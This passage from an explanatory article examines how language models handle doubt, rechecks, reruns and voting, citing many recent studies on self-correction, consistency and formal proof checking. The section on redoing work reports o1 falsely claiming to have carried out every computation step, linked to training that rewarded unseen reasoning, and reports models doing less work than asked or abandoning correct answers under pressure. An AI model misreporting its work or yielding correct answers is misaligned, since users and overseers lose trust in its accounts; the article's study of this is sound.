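Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested the second idea in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy. In some trials they showed Gemma its own first answer, and in others they hid it.

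With a stated accuracy, the right amount of doubt can be calculated. Suppose the model is 80 percent confident in option B, and an adviser that is right 70 percent of the time chooses A. Its confidence in B should fall to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}\approx0.63$$

which is a drop of 17 points, so B remains the better choice. Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have when its first answer was hidden, and twice as far when the answer was visible. In this example, even the smaller factor would take its confidence in B to about 46 percent, and it would switch to A. Supporting advice had almost exactly the effect it should.

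The experiment also found the opposite bias. Gemma was more confident in its answer when it could see that answer, even when the advice was blank, and in that condition it never changed the answer. So the same model could appear stubborn or easily swayed, depending on what it was shown.

A tendency to please the user does not explain these results well, because the contradiction came from another model and the user expressed no preference. But the opposing advice always proposed a different answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models respond to a bare "Are you sure?"

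Other evidence favours a social explanation. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave models pairs of conflicting answers with full reasoning. The rival argument either arrived as a follow-up from the user or appeared beside the first argument for the model to judge. GPT-4.1 gave up 23.5 percent of its right answers in conversation and 13.4 percent as a judge. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 80 and 43 percent. Seven of the eight models yielded more in conversation. The content was the same, so overweighting contradiction cannot by itself explain the difference, although the order of the arguments may have contributed.

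Tone also affected the models, which were persuaded 84.5 percent of the time by the plain statement "The answer should be C" and 56 percent of the time by a full written argument in a neutral style. Strong arguments for wrong answers can still be very effective. In *Who Flips?* (2026), which avoided overt social pressure, they made seven leading models abandon between 17.5 and 97.3 percent of their right answers.

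Neither explanation fits all the results. Both suggest that "You are wrong!" should do more damage than "Are you sure?", since it is the stronger contradiction and the clearer sign of displeasure. That was true for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but "Are you sure?" did more damage to GPT-5.2. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists "self-doubt" and "social conformity" as separate failures. In its example of conformity, a Claude model correctly names Mars as the Red Planet, is told that most people disagree, and switches to Venus. In its example of self-doubt, simple questioning is enough to cause the failure. Both mechanisms probably operate, to degrees that differ between models, so fixing one may not fix the other.

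### What to do with no new information

A system can treat a challenge that brings no new evidence as a request to check its work, without guessing why the user asked. A real check is useful whether the user has seen an error or is merely uneasy, and it is also the best way to pass if the user is testing the system.

The system can check its answer using the steps set out earlier, but it should work through them before it gives a verdict. If it opens its reply with "You're right, I apologise", it has given a verdict before starting the check.

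Some questions can't be answered by reasoning. For example, one question used by Kumaran and colleagues asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer is Michio Sugeno, which a chatbot without a search tool can only recall. If the user asks whether it is sure, it could say: "I can't look this up here, but from memory, my answer is still Michio Sugeno. You could check the IEEE's list of past recipients." The chatbot then keeps its answer without claiming to have checked it, and tells the user where to check.

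A confidence percentage would be a poor answer to such a challenge. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will keep an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. On Tran's trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing. A user who reads "I'm 95 percent sure" may therefore learn only that the model is likely to keep its answer.

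The system can also ask what prompted the doubt, preferably after checking its answer, so that the question doesn't replace the check. If the user replies that a textbook gives a different name, the system has new evidence to weigh. It still shouldn't adopt the textbook's answer automatically, because models readily accept wrong answers. Kim and Khashabi suggest putting the two answers side by side in a new session. In their tests, this separated good corrections from bad ones somewhat better than arguing in the original conversation did.

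The system should give challenged advice the same treatment before referring the user elsewhere. In the migraine case, it could reply: "I suggested ibuprofen without asking how often you take it. Taking it on many days each month can cause headaches. With migraines three or four times a week, it's worth asking a doctor about preventive treatment." This reply still refers the user to a doctor, but it also explains what was wrong with the first suggestion and what to ask about.

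## Redoing the work so that an error can show

All of this assumes that the system does the check. Sometimes a system declines the work, cuts it short, or says it has rechecked an answer without computing anything.

Researchers have hardly studied plain refusals to redo work, and the closest measurements are of responses to first requests. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked for a 1,000-word essay and got 326 words from GPT-4o and 130 from a DeepSeek model. When they added an instruction to be as thorough as possible and raised the temperature slightly, the essays grew to 988 and 712 words, so the models could have done more the first time. But the experiment used only three prompts and older models, so it is weak evidence of how often a current system would skimp on a second attempt.

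There is better evidence of models claiming work they had not done. Halstead and Westover gave two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, a short program that factorises 6,340,427 by trying one divisor after another. The prompt told the models to carry out every step themselves and then say whether they had skipped any. Following the instructions takes more than 1,800 divisions to reach the first factor. Over five versions of the prompt, o1 falsely claimed to have followed the instructions in 123 of 150 runs and admitted in three that it had not. Out of about 150 runs, o1-preview made the false claim in 61 and the admission in 60. The models nearly always concluded that the number was prime, but it is 1,861 × 3,407, as one multiplication confirms.

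Halstead and Westover blame a stage of o1's training in which the program scoring replies had no access to o1's reasoning, so a false account of the method could score as well as a true one. They say o1-preview did not go through this stage, which fits the results, although the two models may differ in other ways.

A model can also skip a check that would take a single step. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave Qwen3-32B small tables with one value missing, a tool that could look it up, and an instruction to treat missing values as unknown. In 33 of 512 replies, the model gave a definite answer that the visible data did not support. Bronder then replayed those 33 cases from the point where the model had answered. The model changed all 33 answers when given evidence against them, but none when given supporting evidence or an extra turn with no new information. A second model, Gemma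 4, looked up the missing value every time.

Although Bronder's tasks were artificial and no user asked for a recheck, they show why accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a model checked. In a related set of 64 cases, 11 of the model's 21 unsupported answers happened to be right.

### What each kind of check can catch

| Way of redoing the work | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
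| Rereading in the same conversation | Slips in written working, and broken rules that are easy to test | Mistakes the model also makes when it judges the answer |
| Re-derivation in a fresh conversation | Chance slips, and errors that came from the earlier discussion | False beliefs in the model's weights |
| A different method | Faults in the first method | Wrong data, or a misread question |
| Running code | Errors in arithmetic and counting | Code that computes the wrong thing |
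| Another model | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Mistakes the two models share |
| A formal checker | Any invalid step in a proof | A theorem that doesn't mean what its reader thinks |

Rereading the o1 model's reply to the factorisation problem would achieve little, because the reply contained no divisions to check. Running the program takes a fraction of a second and finds both factors, but it would not reveal whether the user had mistyped the number.

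### Rereading without outside help

In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model revises its own answer without tools, new facts or outside feedback. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, describe how some earlier successes had depended on an answer key. If the software uses the key to request a revision only when the answer is wrong, the model never has a chance to make a right answer wrong. Users who ask for a recheck normally don't have an answer key.

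Stav and colleagues tested five models without an answer key to see whether the type of task matters. One task was to find values that make a logical formula true. For example, setting B to true satisfies both "A or B" and "not A or B". Finding such values for a long formula is hard, but checking them only requires going through the clauses. All five models improved on this task. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 76 to 94 percent and Mistral Large from 35 to 65 percent, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1 percent of the problems.

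On one set of harder multiple-choice questions, however, Haiku changed wrong answers to right ones on 12.75 percent of the questions and right answers to wrong ones on 13.25 percent, so its accuracy fell slightly. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored worse. Within a large set of reasoning tasks, self-correction helped more when the answers were easier to verify.

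As in Lee's experiment, some of the gain may simply come from the extra reasoning. But *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models became less accurate as their self-corrections grew longer.

Models can recover from some mistakes within the same answer, as *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found by planting errors in their reasoning. But they correct an error more easily when it seems to come from somebody else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this "blind spot" at 64.5 percent on average.

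Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, traced part of the blind spot to the labels that chat software attaches to each message, such as "user" or "tool". They planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to look for mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B did not point out the false step in any of 30 arithmetic cases. It did so in 60 percent of cases when the same step appeared again as a user message, and in 87 percent when the step appeared as a stored memory.

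Final answers did not become more accurate, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false step. The mention still matters when a user asks for verification, because someone who has already copied 96 into a spreadsheet needs to know that it was wrong. Quoting the disputed line back to the model is easy to try, though the experiments had only 30 cases for each pairing of model and task, and the effect was small in some models.

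A second look can also fail because the model judges its work by the same mistaken idea that produced it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten leading models produce something, such as an example of a concept, and then judge whether it met the original requirement. Models that approved their own work more often also repeated more of the physician-confirmed mistakes in a medical dataset. The comparison covers only ten models and one dataset, so it cannot establish why. Still, a developer shouldn't choose a model for checking work merely because it approves its own work more often.

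### A fresh conversation or another model

Starting a new conversation removes the model's first answer from the context. That should help if the first answer was influencing its later answers, but the weights stay the same, and in Tran's trivia test starting a new conversation did not correct any errors.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Song scored each review from 0 to 100 by F1, which rises with the share of real errors found and falls with false alarms. Reviews in a fresh session averaged 28.6. In the original session, a single review averaged 27.1, too close to 28.6 to establish a difference, and a second review averaged 21.7. None of the methods did well. The fresh reviews found only 27 percent of the planted errors, and about two-thirds of the errors they reported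 matched no planted error.

The first version of Song's paper also reported a clear advantage over the single review. Song later checked the records and found that, in one run, 92 percent of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Since nobody could confirm that a model had produced them, Song excluded the run, and that advantage was no longer significant.

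Whoever sets up the review also chooses what the new reviewer sees. In one set-up in *When Tools Lie* (2026), a fresh copy of the model receives only the original problem and the disputed result. It is told that it does not know who produced the result and must not assume it is correct. This prevents the first solver's reasoning from influencing the reviewer, although the disputed result still might.

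Using a different model may also remove some shared mistakes. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A reviewer accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | Right answers rejected, of 52 | Right answers at the end |
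|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The same Gemini model | 41 | 18 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini caught the most errors as its own reviewer, but it also rejected a third of its right answers. It kept 15 of those 18 answers despite its own criticism, and the three it changed became wrong. The gpt-oss reviewer intervened less often and turned no right answers wrong. Llama, which could solve almost none of the problems itself, changed nothing and still doubled the cost.

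The gain with gpt-oss was unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between 64 and 58 could be. The experiment used only one reviewer of each kind, so it can't separate the benefit of a different model family from the particular abilities of gpt-oss.

### A different method or an outside source

A check is more independent when it doesn't repeat the steps that may have gone wrong. The test with differences in the five-number example works this way, and so does multiplying two proposed factors together. For facts, an outside source can provide an independent check. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that correction with outside resources gave steadier results than self-correction alone, and attributed this to the authority of the resources. An irrelevant or mistaken search result can do harm, so the system still has to compare the source with the exact claim in dispute.

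When the claim involves calculation, code is usually the best choice, ideally tested first on a case with a known answer. For example, a program for finding means should return 14 for the five numbers used earlier.

### A proof that readers can check for themselves

Mathematics has the strictest checks. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer usually does it. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program called its *kernel* checks them.

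On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read overnight, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement based its conclusion on four questions that a mathematician's blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), had set out nine days earlier.

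The first is whether the computer's version of the theorem says what mathematicians mean by it. The version here comes from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, which experts had already examined. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, and is short enough to write on one line:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\; s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\},\; s\neq1\;\Longrightarrow\;\operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

Such statements can go wrong in small ways. Xena gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false. The theorem is that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A valid proof may also prove less than a reader expects. OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it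 did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

The second question is whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. The third is whether the code proves the intended statement, which two independent tools confirmed. The last is whether the proof is valid, and several separately written checkers accepted it.

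Relying on several checkers made sense because checkers can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in these bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding flaws in the Lean kernel and its alternatives. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof if set theory is sound.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains the exported proof and commands for checking it. The checker con-leche takes under four minutes on a machine with 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, but readers can run them without it. They still have to trust the short statement being proved, the checker and the computer, but not Alpöge or the AI.

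Sutherland's page also shows how to report a check well. According to the page, five of the proof's 175,187 modules exceeded one checker's step limit but passed after Sutherland raised it. Older versions of two checkers couldn't process the file, so the page lists their results as "declined" rather than as rejections. It marks unfinished checks as still running.

Few everyday answers can be fully checked by formal proof. A proof could establish that a script correctly averages a column of numbers, but not that the column contains response times, because that depends on what somebody recorded.

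### Why the same run can come out differently

Users more often ask to have a script or an agent's task rerun. An ordinary program usually produces exactly the same output when its inputs and software are the same, but a language model on a shared server may not, because other people's requests affect the batch size and therefore the rounding in the model's calculations.

Thinking Machines isolated this effect with a short script that multiplies one row of numbers by a large table, first alone and then in a batch with 2,047 other rows. The results differ by as much as 1,669.25. The gap is large because each result is the sum of thousands of products of up to a million each. Running the script again on the same machine and software gives exactly the same gap, so both calculations are repeatable, and their results differ only because the batch size does.

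*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of graphics processors could also significantly change a model's responses. The problem was worst in reasoning models, where a small early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different answer.

When an agent redoes a task, the result can also differ for other reasons. Somebody may have edited a file since the first run, a website may show new prices, or a script may draw a different random sample of records. The agent may also write a different script the second time. So a mismatch doesn't prove that the first result was wrong, and someone has to find out what changed.

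### Repeating an agent's task safely

The following procedure removes as much of this variation as possible and keeps the repeat from doing harm.

1. Decide what to repeat. Running the saved script again tests whether it produces the reported result. Giving the agent the original request again produces a new attempt at the task.
2. Fix the inputs by using saved copies of the files and web pages. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, shows whether a copy has changed. If only the live page is available, the report should give the date of the new visit.
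3. Fix the versions and seeds. This means the same software, model and settings, and the same seed, the number that starts a program's random draws. A seed makes a script choose the same sample again, but it does not remove the rounding differences on a shared server.
4. Work on a copy in a sandbox, an isolated environment that cannot touch the real files. Xena's author took this precaution with 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean code, which could in theory have deleted everything on the machine.
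5. Block payments, messages and deletions. A stand-in can record what the program would have sent without sending it. If a payment has to go through, the agent should first check the account to see whether the earlier one succeeded. Some payment services also accept an identifier with each request and ignore a second request that carries the same one.
6. Compare the results by a standard chosen in advance. Two files may need to match exactly, two measurements may only need to agree within rounding, and two pieces of prose may only need to make the same claims.

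If the agent cannot meet one of these conditions, it can still run the task when that is safe, but it should say which one. "I got a different total, and the price list has changed since Monday" is more useful than the new total alone.

An agent can repeat its work exactly and get the same wrong answer. Suppose its script adds up invoices for £120, £80, £95, £200 and £105 and reports £480. The script is written to skip a heading on the first line of the file, but this file has no heading, so the script leaves out the £120 invoice. If the agent repeats the whole procedure with the same file, script and software, it produces an identical output file, and the total is still £120 too low.

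A different check exposes the bug, because the file has five lines and the script counted only four invoices. A matching total should raise confidence less when the same error could occur in both runs, and here it was certain to. Until it compares the counts, the agent can truthfully say only that the script returned £480 again. It should then correct the total to £600 and tell the user about the skipped line, since other reports made with the same script may have the same error.

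## How much agreement between repeated runs proves

The invoice script was certain to repeat its error, but a language model adding the same invoices may get them right in one run and wrong in another. Two unrelated errors will rarely produce the same wrong total, so a match between two runs makes the answer somewhat more likely to be right. How much more likely depends mostly on how often the model makes the same mistake in both runs.

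### Taking a vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced *self-consistency*, a way to get better answers from a model. The software runs the same question through the model several times at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning varies, and returns the most common final answer. The term also refers to the share of answers that match the most common one. If five runs give 14, 14, 15, 14 and 13, the method returns 14 and the self-consistency is 60 percent.

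According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), choosing the most common of 40 answers raised the accuracy of PaLM, an early Google model, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on a set of school mathematics problems. This kind of voting can even help a model that is usually wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30 percent of runs and spreads the rest evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 7 percent, so with enough runs the right one wins. But if the model gives the same wrong answer in 40 percent of runs, that answer will win instead.

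Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of being right on each run, whatever the question, and its runs are independent. A majority of five runs is right when at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k}=0.309+0.360+0.168\approx0.84$$

Now suppose another model gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question, and is right on 70 percent of questions. Its average accuracy is also 70 percent, but voting doesn't raise it, because all five answers to any question are identical and so give no more reason to trust the result than one answer would.

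Real models fall between these extremes. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, asked six leading reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school entrance test, five times each. All five answers matched on 89 to 95 percent of the questions, and voting among the five answers raised no model's accuracy by as much as two percentage points. Ku concludes that the remaining errors are deterministic, but GPT-5's results suggest that many were not. Voting raised its accuracy from 97.3 to 99.0 percent by correcting 18 of about 28 wrong first answers, without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Most of GPT-5's errors on this test were therefore due to chance. More runs would probably not fix the ten or so that remained.

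### What a single rerun is worth

A user who asks for a rerun usually wants one more answer, not forty. Bayes' rule gives the value of that second answer from four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the first answer is right, before the rerun.
- *a* is the probability that the rerun repeats the first answer if the first answer is right.
- *r* is the probability that the rerun is wrong if the first answer is wrong.
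- *c* is the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers are the same.

Two runs can match because both are right, which has probability *pa*. They can also match because both are wrong in the same way, which has probability (1 − *p*)*rc*. After a match, the probability that the answer is right is therefore

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{match})=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)\,rc}$$

and after a mismatch, the probability that the first answer is right is

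$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{mismatch})=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)(1-rc)}$$

In the table, *p* = 0.7, *a* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.9 are invented, and the two values of *c* come from an experiment described below.

| Collision index | First answer right, after a match | First answer right, after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 89% | 24% |
| 0.77 | 75% | 43% |

A match between repeated runs cuts the chance of an error from 30 to 11 percent when wrong answers vary from run to run, but only to 25 percent when they tend to coincide.

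In both rows, a mismatch changes the probability that the first answer is right more than a match does. The odds start at 7 to 3. With a collision index of 0.30, a match multiplies those odds by 3.3, while a mismatch divides them by 7.3. With an index of 0.77, the factors are 1.3 and 3.1. A right answer nearly always repeats, so a mismatch is unusual unless the first answer was wrong, while a match is common whether the first answer was right or wrong.

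More generally, a mismatch is stronger evidence than a match whenever *rc*, the chance that a wrong answer repeats, is between 1 − *a* and *a*, which here means between 10 and 90 percent. A match can be stronger when the answer is something like a twelve-digit number, because two unrelated errors are very unlikely to produce the same one.

A mismatch is a reason to doubt the first answer, but not a reason to prefer the second. Two runs with the same settings are interchangeable, so when they differ, each is equally likely to be right, and often both are wrong. (The invented figures above depart slightly from this, with the first run right 70 percent of the time and the second 66 percent.) An agent that replaces its first answer with its second just because the second is newer does no better than choosing at random.

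Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found a similar imbalance in real answers. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, along with altered versions that were, for example, reworded, translated or rearranged. Overall, 91.3 percent of answers were right. Accuracy was 3 points higher (94.2 percent) where the answers to the different versions largely agreed, and 25 points lower (66.3 percent) where they did not. The consistent group still contained 60 percent of the errors, because it contained about nine-tenths of the answers. Rerunning an unchanged question may give different figures.

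### How often wrong answers coincide

The collision index can be estimated from repeated answers to questions with a known answer. If *n* of a model's answers to a question are wrong, and *n*ₐ of those give the particular wrong answer *a*, the index for that question is

$$C=\sum_{a}\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose that of five wrong answers, three are 12 and two are 15. The five form 20 ordered pairs, and 6 + 2 = 8 of them match, so the index is 8/20 = 0.4.

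Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used this measure to test what happens when a model reasons before answering. The Qwen3 models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights, so differences in training don't affect the comparison. Althoubi tested two of them, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and four other models for comparison. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, and the Qwen3 models did this in both modes, which produced 74,944 answers.

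| Test | Model size | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 32 billion | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 32 billion | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science, four options) | 8 billion | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, four of which are shown here. Values are higher on multiple-choice tests because even random picks among three wrong options would match a third of the time.

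One possible explanation is that reasoning removes the easy errors and leaves only hard problems, where a particular mistake is especially tempting. On MATH-500, the smaller model made at least two errors on 117 problems with reasoning off and only 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. The individual estimates are imprecise, and several are compatible with no change, so the main evidence is that all nine moved in the same direction.

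Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. These two effects work against each other. Suppose reasoning raises the accuracy of first answers from 70 to 90 percent and, as for the larger model on MATH-500, raises the collision index from 0.30 to 0.49. With *a* and *r* still at 0.9, two matching answers are right 95 percent of the time, up from 89. The agreed answer is more trustworthy, but the rerun contributes less to that trust, because a match now halves the chance of error instead of cutting it by almost two-thirds.

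When runs disagree, the model's own confidence seems to be little help in choosing between their answers. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes by confidence, across all the models and tests, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, reached a similar result with the probability that a model assigns to its whole answer. That probability often helped to separate questions the model got right from those it got wrong, but it was a poor guide to which of several answers to the same question was right.

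### Agreement on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models of different sizes. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course collected the answers by asking each assigned question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The correlation between how consistently a model answered a question and whether its most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

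The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent answers but not the most accurate ones. Each entry in the GPQA data covers one participant's 50 answers to one question, and in 77 percent of GPT-4.1's entries at least 80 percent of the answers matched. The most common answer was right in 52 percent of those high-agreement entries, only slightly more than the 48 percent across all entries. It was right in about a third of the entries with less agreement, so here too disagreement was more informative than agreement.

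Some of the agreement between GPT-4.1-mini's runs came from a tendency to choose certain positions in the list of options, and had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the model kept the same majority answer across all the orderings only 35 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent. Fifty runs with the options in the same order would not have revealed this tendency.

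The 48 percent figure is not good evidence about other models or easier questions. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and a few of the answer keys may be wrong. None of the three models was a reasoning model. Ding later repeated part of the test with a recorded version and again found GPT-4.1 more consistent than the mini model at the same accuracy, but on only 48 questions. Agreement can be a much better sign of correctness elsewhere. For Althoubi's smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on, it separated right from wrong answers on MATH-500 with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing.

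Voting can do harm on hard questions because an answer the model only slightly prefers becomes almost certain to win, even if it is wrong. If a model chooses the right option 30 percent of the time and one wrong option 50 percent of the time, a vote over 64 answers is almost never right. The same vote is almost always right on a question where the model chooses the right option 45 percent of the time and no other option more than 25 percent.

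Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared single answers with votes over 64 answers on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, using two small models that were not trained to reason. Voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6 percent of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because the gains were rarer but often larger than the losses. A developer who looked only at the averages would conclude that voting was harmless. Llama's results are less surprising than Qwen's because its single-answer accuracy was close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

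Agreement between runs did not show whether the most common answer could be trusted. When at least three-quarters of the answers matched, the most common answer was right 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 percent for Llama, which did slightly better when its answers were more divided. Token probabilities didn't help either. When one of Qwen's answers differed from the most common one, the model typically still gave its chosen letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next option. The answer, whether right or wrong, seems to be settled before the model writes the letter.

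Bahuguna doesn't explain why agreement failed. Althoubi's explanation, concentrated errors, is probably part of the reason, but switching on reasoning can't have caused the concentration in Bahuguna's two models because they don't have a reasoning mode.

### Errors that survive every rerun

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied *self-consistent errors*, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in every sampled run. They took a model's default answer, sampled 15 more, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between runs became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

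Rerunning a model becomes a weaker check for errors as models improve. When a small model makes an error, the next run often gives a different answer, which exposes the problem. A larger model makes fewer errors, but a greater share of them repeat. In one science test of Llama 3.1 8B, a standard detector based on how much a model's answers vary scored 0.88 on errors that varied between runs and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on errors that repeated.

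In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much agreement on wrong answers arises simply because a model tends towards a particular wrong answer on each question. For each batch of runs in Ding's data, they used other batches on the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer, then simulated independent votes at those rates. The simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the GPT-4.1 family's agreement on wrong answers for GPQA and 59 to 78 percent for AIME. In a separate experiment with five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers.

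The gap between the two sets of models may reflect how the researchers collected the answers. Ding's participants used different prompts, while the open-weight models all received the same ones, and differences between batches could account for the unexplained part. If a model consistently tends towards the same wrong answer to a question, asking it 50 times instead of five mostly gives stronger evidence of which answer is its most common.

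Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, worked out when agreement guarantees a right answer. If the most common wrong answer never makes up more than 1/*L* of a model's wrong answers, it can't make up more than 1/*L* of all the model's answers either, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If errors always split evenly between two wrong answers, *L* is 2 and a true share above 50 percent is proof. If all the errors are the same wrong answer, *L* is 1 and no level of agreement proves anything. Calculating *L* for a new question requires knowing the right answer, so developers have to estimate it on test questions and hope that the new ones are similar.

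### Agreement between different models

A second model can help catch some of these errors, since it may not tend to make the same mistakes as the first. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same errors consistently. Their error detectors also caught self-consistent errors more reliably when given information from a second model's internal activity.

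Still, two models' errors overlap more than chance predicts. In the finance experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, when about 45 would be expected if they failed independently. Both findings can be true, because errors can overlap several times more than chance predicts and still mostly differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the overlap is greater between more accurate models. Models from different companies may not be independent either. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

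Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate is

$$e_1e_2+\rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4 percent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this only to 8.2 percent, while keeping it at 0.36 and replacing one model with another that accepts 10 percent of false claims lowers it to 6.3 percent. In this example, using a more accurate second model helps more than using one whose errors are less correlated with the first's.

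Their measurements on 15 open-weight models are consistent with this. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the models' judgements, shared acceptance did not fall at all. Both measures come from classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, so results for written replies may differ somewhat.

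Adding more models brings rapidly diminishing returns. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation *φ* of 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

which gives 2.2 for the nine judges. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.5. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

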